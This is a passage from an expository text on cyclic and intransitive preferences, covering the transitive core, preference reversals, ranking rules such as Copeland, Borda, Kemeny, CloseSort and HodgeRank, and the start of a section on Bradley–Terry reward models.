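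Making both options depend on a coin toss halves the difference in their expected utilities under every utility function. So if every function favoured the sure $50 over the 80% chance of $70, every function would also favour the 50% chance of $50 over the 40% chance of $70. But this person chose the sure $50 in the first case and the 40% chance of $70 in the second, so the rational core leaves both pairs unranked. Someone who thinks certainty deserves extra weight could reasonably object that neither choice was a mistake. The transitive core would suit them better because it keeps this person's whole ranking.

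### Fishburn's preferences

Fishburn's *skew-symmetric bilinear* model allows cycles among both prizes and gambles. A function φ(x,y) measures how strongly a person prefers prize x to prize y, with φ(y,x) = −φ(x,y). To compare gambles p and q, we average φ(x,y) over independent draws of x from p and y from q. The person likes p at least as much as q when this average is at least zero. Some preference models used for language models have the same form.

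If φ(x,y) = Q(u(x) − u(y)), we get the version of regret theory in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (2023), which compares gambles by their probability distributions. In this version, the three gambles in the regret cycle tie because they have the same distribution.

Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok show that the rational core ranks p at least as high as q exactly when p has at least as high an average of φ(·,y) as q for every fixed prize y. Each prize y is a reference point that supplies one utility function, much as each reference date supplied one discount function. Here the independent part alone gives the rational core. If we mix p and q each with a large share of the same gamble r, the comparison comes to depend on whether p does better against r than q does. Independence therefore requires p to do at least as well as q against every r, and the resulting ranking is already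 transitive.

For example, suppose the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with a strength of 1, and prefers each of them to D with a strength of 2. The four utility functions are as follows.

| Reference prize | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The person now chooses between B for sure and a gamble that gives A with probability a and D otherwise. They choose B whenever a is below two thirds. The rational core ranks B above the gamble only if a is at most one half. When a is 0.6, the function for reference prize A gives the gamble −0.8 and B −1, so the functions rank the two options differently. The core never ranks the gamble above B, even when a is close to 1, because the function for reference prize C always gives B the higher value.

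### Preference reversals

Fishburn's model attracted interest partly because it can explain *preference reversals*, which Slovic and Lichtenstein first demonstrated in 1968. People often choose a high chance of a small prize over a low chance of a large one, but ask a higher price to sell the second gamble. Suppose someone chooses a 90% chance of $10 over a 20% chance of $60, but would sell the first for $8 and the second for $11. If their choices between cash and gambles match these prices, they prefer $9 to the first gamble, the first gamble to the second, and the second gamble to $9.

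Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok prove that the rational core contains no such reversals if the preferences meet the earlier conditions and are monotonic. One gamble dominates another if, for every amount of money, it gives at least as high a chance of winning that amount or more. Monotonicity requires the preferences to be transitive with respect to dominance. For example, if p dominates q and the person chooses q over r, they must also choose p over r.

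To see why reversals are impossible, let s be the lowest sure amount that the core ranks at least as high as p. Monotonicity guarantees that one exists, because the largest prize for sure dominates every gamble. If the core ranks p at least as high as q, then by transitivity it ranks s at least as high as q. The lowest sure amount ranked at least as high as q therefore can't be more than s.

Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok suggest that reversals probably come from comparisons that people feel conflicted about. But their proof would work for any continuous, transitive ranking in which the largest prize is at least as good as every gamble, so it is weak evidence about the cause. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1989), in *Preference Reversal*, compare two explanations. One is that people respond differently when they set a price than when they choose. In that case, someone who asks $11 for a gamble might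 still choose $9 over it, and there would be no cycle to resolve. The other is that people have stable but intransitive preferences, as regret theory predicts. If so, cycles should also appear when people only make choices.

According to Humphrey, experiments by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden in 1989 and 1991 found significant violations of transitivity in the direction that regret theory predicts. Starmer and Sugden later pointed to framing and event-splitting as other possible causes. In event-splitting, people give a prize more weight when the description divides the event that leads to it into several parts. *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty* repeated the questions and estimated a separate error rate for each choice. Very few people repeated an intransitive pattern.

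## How much does the transitive core leave undecided, and how can the rest be filled in?

Reversing one preference can remove 17 of 45 comparisons from the transitive core, and the core of a strict three-option cycle contains no comparisons at all. Whether this matters in practice depends on how people are inconsistent. Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, applied the core to two sets of real choices and found that it usually narrowed a menu to one or two options.

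The laboratory data come from an experiment by Manzini and Mariotti, in which 102 Italian students chose among plans that paid €48 in instalments over nine months. The payments rose over time in one plan, fell in another, stayed constant in a third and came mostly at the end in the fourth. Students saw two sets of these four plans, one paying in two instalments and the other in three. Each student chose from every possible menu within each set, which made 22 choices.

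The field data cover ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 Americans who lived alone. Bouacida and Martin combined each month's food purchases into a bundle, so each household had 120 bundles and 7,140 pairs to compare. They defined a month's menu as all of the household's bundles that, at that month's prices, cost no more than the household spent that month.

In both data sets, a choice of x when y was available counts as a preference for x over y. Because a pair can appear on several menus, a person can choose x over y on one occasion and y over x on another, which Bouacida and Martin call a *direct cycle*. Counting cycles of any length, 53% of the students and all the households were inconsistent. The results below are for these 54 students and 1,193 households.

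### The strict unambiguous choice relation

Bouacida and Martin compared the core with the *strict unambiguous choice relation*, the cautious standard from Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond revealed preference* (2009). This relation ranks x above y if, when both were available, the person sometimes chose x but never y.

Suppose the person in the money example is offered all three sums at once and takes $250 in two weeks. They have chosen $250 over $100 today from the menu of three, but $100 over $250 from the pair, so the relation leaves these two undecided. It still ranks $250 above $200 next week, and $200 above $100, because no choice contradicts either ranking. Only $250 has nothing ranked above it. The transitive core keeps none of these preferences, because the choice of $100 over $250 conflicts with both of the others.

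As the example shows, the unambiguous choice relation need not be transitive, so it isn't always a partial ranking. Ruling out cycles also requires choices from larger menus. If someone has chosen from every menu, the relation can't contain a cycle, because their choice from the menu of all the cycle's members would contradict the relation's ranking of another member above the chosen one. But if the person in the money example had chosen only from pairs, the relation would contain the whole cycle. The grocery data can lack the necessary choices too, since a household may never have been able to afford all the bundles in a cycle in the same month. The relation had cycles for 19% of households.

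The core had no cycles. This follows from the definition of the core, although Bouacida and Martin present it as an empirical result. The core is transitive even when comparisons are missing, so a cycle would mean that the household strictly preferred a bundle to itself.

In this test, the core can never decide more pairs than the unambiguous choice relation, because Bouacida and Martin don't allow ties. If someone chose each of two options over the other, Bouacida and Martin's version of the core leaves the pair undecided. Nishimura's original version would record a tie, which other comparisons can sometimes break. For the coffee drinker's cups with 0, 6 and 12 grains of sugar, the version without ties keeps only the ranking of 0 above 12, while the original ranks all three. The test may therefore understate what the core can decide.

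### How far the two rules narrow a menu

Both rules predict that a person will choose an option with nothing on the menu ranked above it. *Selten's index*, which the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991, is higher for predictions that are correct and narrow. It equals r − a, where r is the share of choices a rule predicts correctly and a is the share of the menu it allows. With two options on the menu, a rule that correctly picks one scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, and a rule that allows both scores 1 − 1 = 0.

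Neither rule contradicts the choices it is built from, so r is 1 for those choices, and the index measures only how far the rule narrows the menu. The highest possible score depends on menu size. Each set of four plans has six menus of two, four of three and one of four, so a rule that always left one option would average 0.58.

| | Students: core | Students: unambiguous choice | Households: core | Households: unambiguous choice |
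|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs decided | 76% | 80% | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| Options left per menu | 1.38 | 1.32 | 1.60 | 1.31 |
| Selten's index | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Highest possible index | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Index for simulated random choices | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Correct predictions for a menu left out of the data | 94% | 91% | 80% | 69% |

The results varied around these averages. The core decided 11 of the 12 pairs for 46% of the inconsistent students, but six or fewer for 13%.

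The laboratory result is more convincing because the core scored far better on the students' choices than on random ones. In the grocery data, random choices score almost as well as real ones, probably because of differences in spending. A household that spends $300 one month and $200 the next could usually have afforded the second bundle in the first month, but not the first bundle in the second. The $300 bundle then ranks higher whatever it contains, and the purchases in those two months can't contradict each other. Real and random purchases differ more in the share of pairs the core left undecided, which was 1.5% for real households and 4.9% for random purchases.

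The last row of the table shows how the rules did on choices they hadn't used. For the households, the core was right more often than the unambiguous choice relation, and its index was also higher, at 0.72 against 0.61, even though the core allowed more options. For the students, the two indices were almost equal.

### Why the core did well

How much the core leaves undecided depends mostly on the number of direct cycles. The inconsistent students had an average of 2.4 direct cycles among their 12 pairs, and half of them had no more than one. Neither the core nor the unambiguous choice relation ranks the two options in a direct cycle, but cycles of three can leave further pairs undecided by the core, as in the money example. On average, 79% of a student's cycles of two or three options were direct, which helps explain why the core decided almost as many pairs as the unambiguous choice relation.

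It also matters which pairs remain undecided. Bouacida and Martin imagine two consumers who both waver between B₁ and B₂. One prefers A to both, so the undecided pair doesn't affect the choice from all three. The other prefers both to A, so B₁ and B₂ both remain possible choices. Differences of these kinds explain 90% of the variation in the core's index among the students and 85% among the households.

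Bouacida and Martin expect both rules to decide less when the way options are presented pushes people towards conflicting choices. The core could also do worse when people compare each pair only once and never choose from larger menus. Such data can't contain direct cycles, so any strict inconsistency must involve at least three options. A high index shows that the core gives precise guidance, but Bouacida and Martin leave open whether that guidance is good.

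### Choosing from the top cycle

The discarded choices can help settle what the core leaves undecided. Nishimura and Ok pair them with the person's sure comparisons and call the result a *preference structure*.

To choose from a menu, the person first rejects every option that is surely worse than another on the menu. They then choose from the *top cycle* of the remaining options, the smallest group whose members all beat every remaining option outside it.

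We can try this on the numbers from 1 to 10, where the person prefers the larger number except that they prefer 1 over 10. If we treat the core as the sure ranking, 9 is surely better than every number from 2 to 8, so the first step leaves only 1, 9 and 10. These form a cycle (10 beats 9, 9 beats 1 and 1 beats 10), so the person may choose any of the three. Without the first step, the top cycle would contain all ten numbers.

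If 1 is not on the menu, only 9 and 10 survive, and the person chooses 10 because they prefer it to 9. The core had dropped this preference, but it creates no cycle on this menu. The method can therefore use a discarded preference whenever the rest of its cycle is absent.

The method can't break a strict cycle among the options that survive the first step. Nishimura and Ok prove that if it always leaves someone with exactly one option, their preferences must already be transitive. Adding an option can also make a previously rejected one acceptable again. Suppose a person prefers x to y, is indifferent between z and each of the other two, and is sure of none of these comparisons. They choose x when only x and y are available, but if we add z, they may choose any of the three, including y.

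Nishimura and Ok also consider someone who follows an adviser's complete ranking whenever they are unsure. That ranking must agree with every comparison the person is sure of, but many rankings may do so. For the numbers from 1 to 10, 90 different strict rankings agree with the core, because 1 and 10 can each go anywhere while the order of the other numbers is fixed. One adviser could put 10 first and 1 last, and another could do the reverse.

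### Choosing a weight between two bounds

Sometimes an incomplete ranking gives each option a range of possible values. In the earlier three-date example, under the core's discount functions, a reward with utility 100 at date 2 is worth between 64 and 70 at date 0. We could complete the ranking by choosing one value from each range.

Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, study this problem for *equivalent income*, the income that, combined with perfect health and social relations, a person would find exactly as good as their present life. A person who can't compare some of these combinations with their present life has a range of equivalent incomes instead of a single figure.

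Burone and Decancq propose four axioms for turning the range into a single measure of well-being:

- Two people with the same range have the same well-being.
- If both of one person's bounds are at least as high as another's, so is their well-being.
- There is a fixed weight α between 0 and 1 such that well-being stays the same if the upper bound falls and the lower bound rises, provided that α times the fall equals 1 − α times the rise.
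- If the range is a single income, well-being equals that income.

They prove that well-being must then equal (1 − α) × lower bound + α × upper bound. This is a *Hurwicz rule*, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz. When α is strictly between 0 and 1, the proof is short. Let l and u be the lower and upper bounds, and let c = (1 − α)l + αu. Shrinking the range to the single income c lowers the upper bound by (1 − α)(u − l) and raises the lower bound by α(u − l). The drop times α equals the rise times (1 − α), so by the third axiom well-being doesn't change. By the fourth axiom, it equals c.

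The third axiom largely determines the result, because it already assumes a constant rate of exchange between the two bounds. The geometric mean, √(lu), satisfies the other three axioms. Burone and Decancq defend the third as a simple way to make explicit a choice that any complete ranking requires. The axioms don't determine α.

Burone and Decancq assume that preferences are transitive, so their rule doesn't apply directly to cyclic choices. But the core is transitive, and we can apply their rule to its ranges. The table shows the results for the three-date example, with all values expressed in utility at date 0.

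| Weight on the upper bound (α) | 67 at date 0 | 82 at date 1 | 100 at date 2 | Ranking of dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 65.6 | 64 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 68.7 | 67 | 1, then 0 and 2 tied |
| 1 | 67 | 71.75 | 70 | 1, 2, 0 |

The ranking also depends on the date at which we express the values. At date 1, the lower bounds are 76.6 for the date-0 reward, 82 for the date-1 reward and 80 for the date-2 reward. A weight of 0 then ranks the rewards by date as 1, 2, 0 instead of 0, 1, 2. We would therefore need to justify both the weight and the reference date.

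In practice, the weight also changes who counts as worst off. Burone and Decancq surveyed 2,050 Dutch adults and used each weight to find the worst-off tenth. Fewer than half of the group at α = 0 were still in it at α = 1. The lower bound (α = 0) mostly picks out people who are unsure, even though it looks like the cautious choice. At α = 0, 65% of the worst-off had answered "Don't know" at some point, and their average income was €1,606 a month. At α = 1, the figures were 20% and €1,075.

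### Asking again or leaving the pair undecided

More questions can help if the person has a preference that the data don't yet show clearly. Repeating a doubtful comparison usually helps the core more than adding new options, since new options can create conflicts but can't remove any. With the numbers from 1 to 10, the obvious pair to repeat is 1 and 10. If the person now prefers 10 and we replace the old answer, the core keeps all 45 comparisons. If we keep both answers and record a tie, the core gains only one comparison, 10 over 1.

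Asking more questions doesn't close every gap. Burone and Decancq asked people up to ten questions, each of which halved the range of possible equivalent incomes. After five questions, about 86% of pairs of people had ranges that no longer overlapped, and after ten, only 88% did. This is partly because the survey stopped as soon as someone answered "Don't know", which 26% of respondents did. They took longer to give that answer than others took to answer the same question, which suggests they found the comparison hard and weren't just careless.

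*A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) notes that someone with transitive but incomplete preferences may choose in cycles when forced to pick something. Ties cause a similar problem if people can't report them. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose several items from each of 50 menus. Most came close to maximizing a utility function, typically with more than three ties.

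If people abstain on some pairs, Nishimura's theorem no longer applies to the core, because it requires an answer for every pair. Allowing abstention may also leave some cycles in place. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports both incomplete and intransitive preferences in the same data on choice under uncertainty, and notes that nobody has yet tested a model of such choices that allows for both.

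## How do methods that always return a full ranking settle a cycle?

Someone who needs a full ranking and can't ask more questions must override at least one preference in every strict cycle. Some rules count comparisons and others weight them by strength, and the choice of rule can change which option comes first.

The four options below show the difference. Their numbers are those in an example by Liu and colleagues, divided by ten. The *log-odds* of a comparison are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first option's chance of winning to its chance of losing, so 0 means both options are equally likely to win.

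| Comparison | Log-odds | Chance that the first option wins |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | 2.5 | 92% |
| A over B | 1.5 | 82% |
| A over D | 0.8 | 69% |
| D over C | 0.6 | 65% |
| B over C | 0.5 | 62% |
| B over D | 0.2 | 55% |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is a cycle. A, D and C form another. The transitive core keeps only the preference for B over D. Nothing conflicts with it, because A beats both B and D, and both beat C.

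Five common rules give these results:

| Rule | Ranking | Comparisons it contradicts | Their total log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting wins (Copeland) | A and B tie, then C and D tie | C over A | 2.5 |
| Fewest reversals | A, B, D, C | C over A | 2.5 |
| Most likely order | C, A, B, D | B over C, D over C | 1.1 |
| Adding win probabilities (Borda) | C, A, D, B | B over C, D over C, B over D | 1.3 |
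| Least squares (HodgeRank) | C, A, D, B | B over C, D over C, B over D | 1.3 |

### Counting wins

The Copeland rule gives each option one point for every option it beats and half a point for every tie. A and B get two points each, and C and D get one each. Scoring uses each pair once, so the work grows only with the square of the number of options. The margin of a win doesn't affect the score, so C gets the same one point for beating A 92% of the time as B gets for beating D 55% of the time.

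Counting wins never contradicts the transitive core. Let W(x) be the number of options that x is at least as good as, and L(x) the number that are at least as good as x. Ties count in both, so W(x) − L(x) equals wins minus losses, which gives the same order as the Copeland score. If the core places x at least as high as y, then x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so W(x) ≥ W(y). Anything at least as good as x is also at least as good as y, so L(x) ≤ L(y). If the core ranks x strictly higher, at least one of these inequalities is strict, so x has the higher Copeland score.

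Nishimura states the same result for the point system, which ranks options by W alone. Without L, the part about strict rankings fails when there are ties. With three cups of coffee containing 0, 6 and 12 grains of sugar, the core ranks the 0-grain cup above the 6-grain cup, but the point system ties them because the drinker finds each at least as good as all three cups.

### Adding up win probabilities

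The Borda rule ranks each option by the sum of its chances of beating each of the others. In an election, this is the same as giving each voter's last choice no points, the next one up one point, and so on. The totals here are 1.66 for C, 1.58 for A, 1.41 for D and 1.35 for B. C loses two of its three comparisons but comes first because it beats A so decisively.

Borda puts D above B, which contradicts the only comparison in the core. B narrowly beats D, but D does better than B against both A and C. D has a 31% chance of beating A, compared with 18% for B, and a 65% chance of beating C, compared with 62% for B. The core depends only on which option wins each comparison. Here Borda's answer seems at least as reasonable, since B's lead over D is so small.

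In other cases Borda overrides preferences that were already consistent. Suppose A beats both B and C with log-odds of 0.1, and B beats C with log-odds of 3. These preferences give the order A, B, C, but A's win probabilities sum to 1.05 and B's to 1.43, so Borda puts B first.

### Majority voting

Nishimura also applies the core to majority preferences, in elections where every voter has a strict ranking, and proves three results:

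- If every voter prefers x to y, the core ranks x strictly above y.
- If x beats every other option by majority, the core ranks x strictly above them all.
- If the options split into two groups, and everything in the first beats everything in the second, the core keeps all of those comparisons.

The first result holds because, if everyone prefers x to y, every voter who prefers y to some z also prefers x to z. So if y does at least as well as z in the vote, x does too. By the same argument, any option that does at least as well as x also does at least as well as y. For the third result, a conflicting option would have to belong to one of the two groups. It can't be in the first, because then y could not be at least as good as it, and it can't be in the second, because then it could not be at least as good as x. The second result is the special case of the third in which the first group has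 one member.

One of Nishimura's elections has the same pattern of wins as the four-option table. With the options renamed to match, the three voters' rankings are B > D > C > A, A > B > D > C, and C > A > B > D. All three voters prefer B to D, which is the comparison the core keeps.

Nishimura uses an example election to defend the core against the covering relation, and the same election also shows how the core differs from the point system. One version of the election has 102 voters and five policies.

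| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 50 | X, P, Q, R, Y |
| 51 | Y, X, P, Q, R |
| 1 | R, Q, P, Y, X |

X is the broadly acceptable policy and Y is the divisive one. Y beats X by 52 votes to 50 and ties with P, Q and R at 51 votes each. The point system puts Y first because Y beats or ties every other policy. The core leaves X and Y unranked because X beats P and P ties with Y. Nishimura therefore suggests treating the core as the more reliable part of the point system's ranking.

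But Y wins only because the point system counts a tie as a full win. With half a point for a tie, X scores 3 and Y scores 2.5. Borda gives X 353 points and Y 205. The core also has a weakness here that Nishimura doesn't mention, which is that it leaves X and P unranked although 101 of the 102 voters prefer X to P. It does so because P ties with Y and Y beats X by two votes. This can happen when a rule ignores the size of majorities.

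### Reversing the fewest comparisons

A third approach finds the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons. If we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, the arrows that this order reverses form a *minimum feedback arc set*, the smallest set whose reversal removes every cycle. In the four-option table, every cycle includes C's win over A, and reversing that result alone gives the order A, B, D, C.

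The rule works well when a single preference causes all the cycles. In the example of the numbers from 1 to 10, it reverses only the preference for 1 over 10 and keeps the other 44, whereas the core keeps 28.

If there are no ties, this rule also agrees with the core. Suppose the core ranks x above y, but an order places y above x. Swapping the two removes the reversal of the preference for x over y. For each option between them, the swap can't increase the number of reversals, because x beats everything that y beats. So the original order didn't have the fewest reversals.

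Finding the best order is hard when there are many options. Four options have 24 possible orders, but 20 have about 2.4 billion billion. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Song, Yang and Zang (2026), in *Tournament Ranking*, note that polynomial-time methods can still get as close to the minimum as we like. They also give fast exact algorithms for data in which the smallest total weight of arrows that must be removed to break every cycle always equals the largest number of cycles that can be packed into the data without using any arrow more often than its weight allows.

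### Finding the most likely order

The order A, B, D, C contradicts only one comparison, C over A, but that comparison is the strongest in the table. Liu and colleagues instead choose the order with the highest *likelihood*, the product of the probabilities that each option beats every option below it. This is the chance that one new, independent comparison of every pair would reproduce the whole order. The likelihood is 3.8% for C, A, B, D and 0.9% for A, B, D, C.

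Placing the loser of a comparison above the winner lowers the log-likelihood by the log-odds of that comparison. The most likely order is therefore the one whose reversed comparisons have the smallest total log-odds. For example, C, A, B, D is more likely than A, B, D, C because it reverses two weak comparisons with total log-odds of 1.1, while A, B, D, C reverses one comparison with log-odds of 2.5. In random examples of the kind that Liu and colleagues study, the order with the fewest reversals differed from the most likely order in 15% of cases with four options and 64% of cases with 32.

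This is a weighted version of Kemeny's 1959 voting rule, which chooses the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (2026) explains that this is the same as reversing the majorities with the smallest total margin, and proves that finding such a ranking is NP-hard even with three voters. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) shows that if all the margins are equal, Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that reverses the fewest majorities.

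A simpler rule ranks options by the total weight of the comparisons against them. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026) reports that this ranking never has more than five times the minimum disagreement. If the two weights in each pair add up to one, as win probabilities do, this is the Borda order.

Unlike the two counting rules, the most likely order can contradict the core. Suppose we raise the log-odds of D over C from 0.6 to 1.2. Every comparison still has the same winner, so the core still ranks B above D. But the order C, A, B, D now reverses comparisons whose log-odds total 1.7, while the total for D, C, A, B is only 1.5. The second order is now the most likely, and it ranks D above B.

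### Close and Sort

Liu and colleagues' method, CloseSort, can find the most likely order without a long search when the table of log-odds has *rank two*. This means that each option i has a pair of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) such that the log-odds of i over j equal xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ. The four-option table is an example. The pairs (4, −3) for A, (1, 3) for B, (−3, −4) for C and (0, 2) for D give ten times its log-odds. For A over B, the formula gives 4 × 3 − (−3) × 1 = 15, and the log-odds in the table are 1.5.

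We can draw each pair of numbers as an arrow. The method then has three steps:

1. Add a closing arrow that brings the sum of all the arrows to zero. Here it is (−2, 2).
2. Sort the arrows by direction, going anticlockwise.
3. Start just after the closing arrow and read off the options.

The closing arrow points at 135 degrees. C comes next at 233 degrees, followed by A at 323, B at 72 and D at 90, so the order is C, A, B, D.

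This works because the arrows, laid end to end in any order, form a closed polygon. Twice its signed area equals the total log-odds of the comparisons that the order respects minus the total of those it reverses. The area is largest when the arrows turn steadily in one direction, as they do when sorted by direction. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which every arrow has the form (score, 1), so the method sorts the scores.

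The polygon also shows how far the best order is ahead of the runner-up. The gap is the smallest loss from swapping two neighbours or moving an option from one end of the ranking to the other. In the example, swapping B and D loses only 0.2, so C, A, B, D is about 1.2 times as likely as C, A, D, B. Borda and least squares both return the runner-up.

With 18 options, CloseSort took 52 millionths of a second once it had the arrows, while an exact search took 0.44 seconds. But CloseSort needs a comparison for every pair, and real data rarely have rank two. Liu and colleagues therefore fit the closest rank-two table and sort that. The resulting order is certain to be the most likely one for the original data too if the fitting errors, summed over all pairs, are smaller than the gap between it and the second most likely order.

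They tested this on the 3,600 sets of language-model judgements described earlier, each with seven AI systems. The rank-two table captured 89% of the squared log-odds on average. They scored each ranking by the log-odds it respected minus the log-odds it reversed, then measured how far that score fell below the best possible score, as a share of the total log-odds. In the 1,249 sets with a majority cycle, this shortfall averaged 5.5% for CloseSort, 7.1% for Copeland and 9.9% for Borda.

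Copeland did better on the sets without a cycle, and slightly better over all 3,600 sets. This makes sense, because counting wins recovers the original order whenever the data are consistent and have no ties. The test somewhat favours CloseSort, since it scores each ranking by the quantity that CloseSort is designed to maximize. With only seven systems, a computer could find the exact best order by checking all 5,040 possible orders. The strength of each comparison mattered little in the final step. A method that used the same arrows but only the winner of each comparison did only 0.1 percentage points worse on the cyclic sets.

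A stronger argument for CloseSort is that it can reduce noise. Liu and colleagues simulated comparisons among 14 options from known probabilities. CloseSort's ranking fitted those probabilities better than the exact best order for the observed data in 69% of cases with four comparisons per pair, and in 86% with 64. However, the true log-odds in these simulations had rank two, as the method assumes, so the results don't show how well it works when that assumption is wrong.

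### Separating scores from cycles

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, take a different approach, which they call HodgeRank. It gives each option a score s and chooses the scores that minimize

the sum over all pairs of w(x,y) × (s(x) − s(y) − Y(x,y))².

Here Y(x,y) is the observed strength of x over y, and w(x,y) is usually the number of times people compared the pair. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and the computation needed to solve it grows at most with the cube of the number of options. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses the method to rank language models, with the share of wins minus the share of losses as Y.

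If every pair has the same weight, an option's score is the sum of its strengths against the others, divided by the number of options. When Y is wins minus losses, these scores give the Borda order. With log-odds, the order can differ from Borda's, but the two agree in the example, where the scores are 0.35 for C, −0.05 for A, −0.10 for D and −0.20 for B.

The scores explain part of each comparison, and the rest is cyclic.

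| Comparison | Log-odds | Difference in scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | 2.5 | 0.40 | 2.10 |
| A over B | 1.5 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| A over D | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| D over C | 0.6 | −0.45 | 1.05 |
| B over C | 0.5 | −0.55 | 1.05 |
| B over D | 0.2 | −0.10 | 0.30 |

In the cyclic part, every option's wins and losses cancel, so there is no reason to rank any option above another. A, for example, gains 1.35 and 0.75 and loses 2.10.

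Jiang and colleagues measure the importance of the part that the scores don't explain by its share of the squared strengths, which they call the *cyclicity ratio*. In the example it is 9.09 out of 9.79, or 93%. When the ratio is this high, they don't think any ranking of the data is reasonable. The ratio is an advantage of HodgeRank, since readers can't tell from the order C, A, D, B alone that the scores explain only 7% of the data.

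The data give that order little support, as small changes to the method show. Jiang and colleagues also consider minimizing absolute errors instead of squared errors, which makes the result less sensitive to extreme comparisons. In the example, this puts A first and C last, with B and D in either order.

A ranking can still be partly useful when the cyclic part is large. Jiang and colleagues imagine food lovers who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The ranking is then reliable for foods that are far apart in it, but not for neighbours.

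Working out which cycles are responsible is harder. Singh and Davidov point out that with four or more options, different combinations of three-option cycles can produce the same cyclic part. The room for cycles also grows with the number of options. For 20 options, it takes 19 numbers to describe the score part and 171 for the cyclic part.

### Editing preferences on a graph

Writers on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, have proposed similar repairs for a single person or AI system. One motive is that an AI assistant learning a person's preferences might find a cycle in them. niplav's draft *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones* represents preferences as arrows between options and looks for the strict ranking that requires the fewest added or deleted arrows. Reversing an arrow counts as two edits.

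A longer treatment, *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, proves that this is the same as deleting a minimum feedback arc set and then filling in the missing comparisons in every possible way. The method is therefore NP-hard too, and it often gives several equally near rankings. The post's counts of these rankings cover every possible set of arrows on up to five options and a sample of 1,580 sets on seven.

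| Number of options | Average number of nearest rankings | Share of cases with only one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 28% |
| 4 | 4.9 | 16% |
| 5 | 9.4 | 10% |
| 7 | 36.4 | 4% |

These averages include cases with many missing or two-way arrows, so they overstate the problem for someone who has given a strict answer about every pair. With three options and strict answers, six of the eight possible patterns are consistent and have one nearest ranking each. The other two are cycles with three nearest rankings each, so the average is 1.5. The four-option table has only one nearest ranking, which is A, B, D, C.

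The post suggests treating the nearest rankings as voters and combining them with a voting rule. This doesn't help with the simplest cycle, a strict cycle of three. The three rankings nearest to it have the same pattern as those of the three snack eaters, so a majority vote among them reproduces the cycle, and the Borda count gives a tie. A reader of niplav's draft suggested using people's preferences about their own preferences, for instance by giving some edits more weight than others. That could break the tie, but it requires information that isn't in the original comparisons.

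We might also want a method to preserve the parts of someone's preferences that were already consistent. For example, a person's preferences could be consistent among fruits and among dairy products, but not among foods in general. The post proves that any method that preserves each such part in at least one of its rankings must sometimes return an enormous number of rankings.

For example, suppose ten separate three-option cycles are stacked so that every option in a higher cycle beats every option in a lower one. Each of the largest consistent parts contains one pair from every cycle, so there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such parts. Any ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in each cycle, so it preserves at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of these parts. Covering them all would take at least 58 rankings, and this number grows exponentially with the number of cycles.

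### When some pairs were never compared

All these rules are easier to defend when people have compared every pair equally often. Csató (2018), in *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons*, proves that no ranking method for incomplete data can satisfy both of two conditions that seem reasonable:

- *Independence of irrelevant matches* requires the order of two options to depend only on comparisons that involve at least one of them.
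- *Self-consistency* requires an option to rank at least as high as another if it has equally good results against equally strong opponents, and strictly higher if its results are better or its opponents stronger. The ranking itself determines how strong the opponents are.

Four players are enough to show the conflict. A and D each play B and C, but A never plays D and B never plays C. If all four matches are draws, self-consistency requires all four players to tie.

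Now suppose that C beats D instead. This match doesn't involve A or B, so independence requires A and B to remain tied. C and D can't tie, because they drew with equally strong opponents and C beat D. But then A and B can't tie either, because they drew with each other and A's other draw was against C while B's was against D, and C and D aren't equally strong.

The conflict disappears with complete data, because Borda satisfies both conditions. In this tournament, where the data are incomplete, Borda keeps A and B tied because neither has won or lost a match. Least squares counts C's win as one point and gives scores of 0.375 to C, 0.125 to A, −0.125 to B and −0.375 to D. It places A above B because A drew with the stronger opponent.

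Csató thinks ranking methods should give up independence when players face different opponents. Independence means that a new comparison between two options never changes the order of two others. A method that keeps it can let a player rise in the ranking just by facing weaker opponents. This is a good reason to prefer least squares, which gives up independence, to a simple total when some comparisons are missing.

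## What does a reward model learn from cyclic feedback?

A reward model gives every answer a single score, so it can't represent a cycle. The scores it learns from cyclic feedback depend on which pairs of answers people compared and how often.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually take a language model and add a small final layer that produces one number, the reward r, for each answer. The predicted probability that people prefer answer x to answer y is

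σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training minimizes the average, over all the comparisons in the data, of

−ln σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer)).

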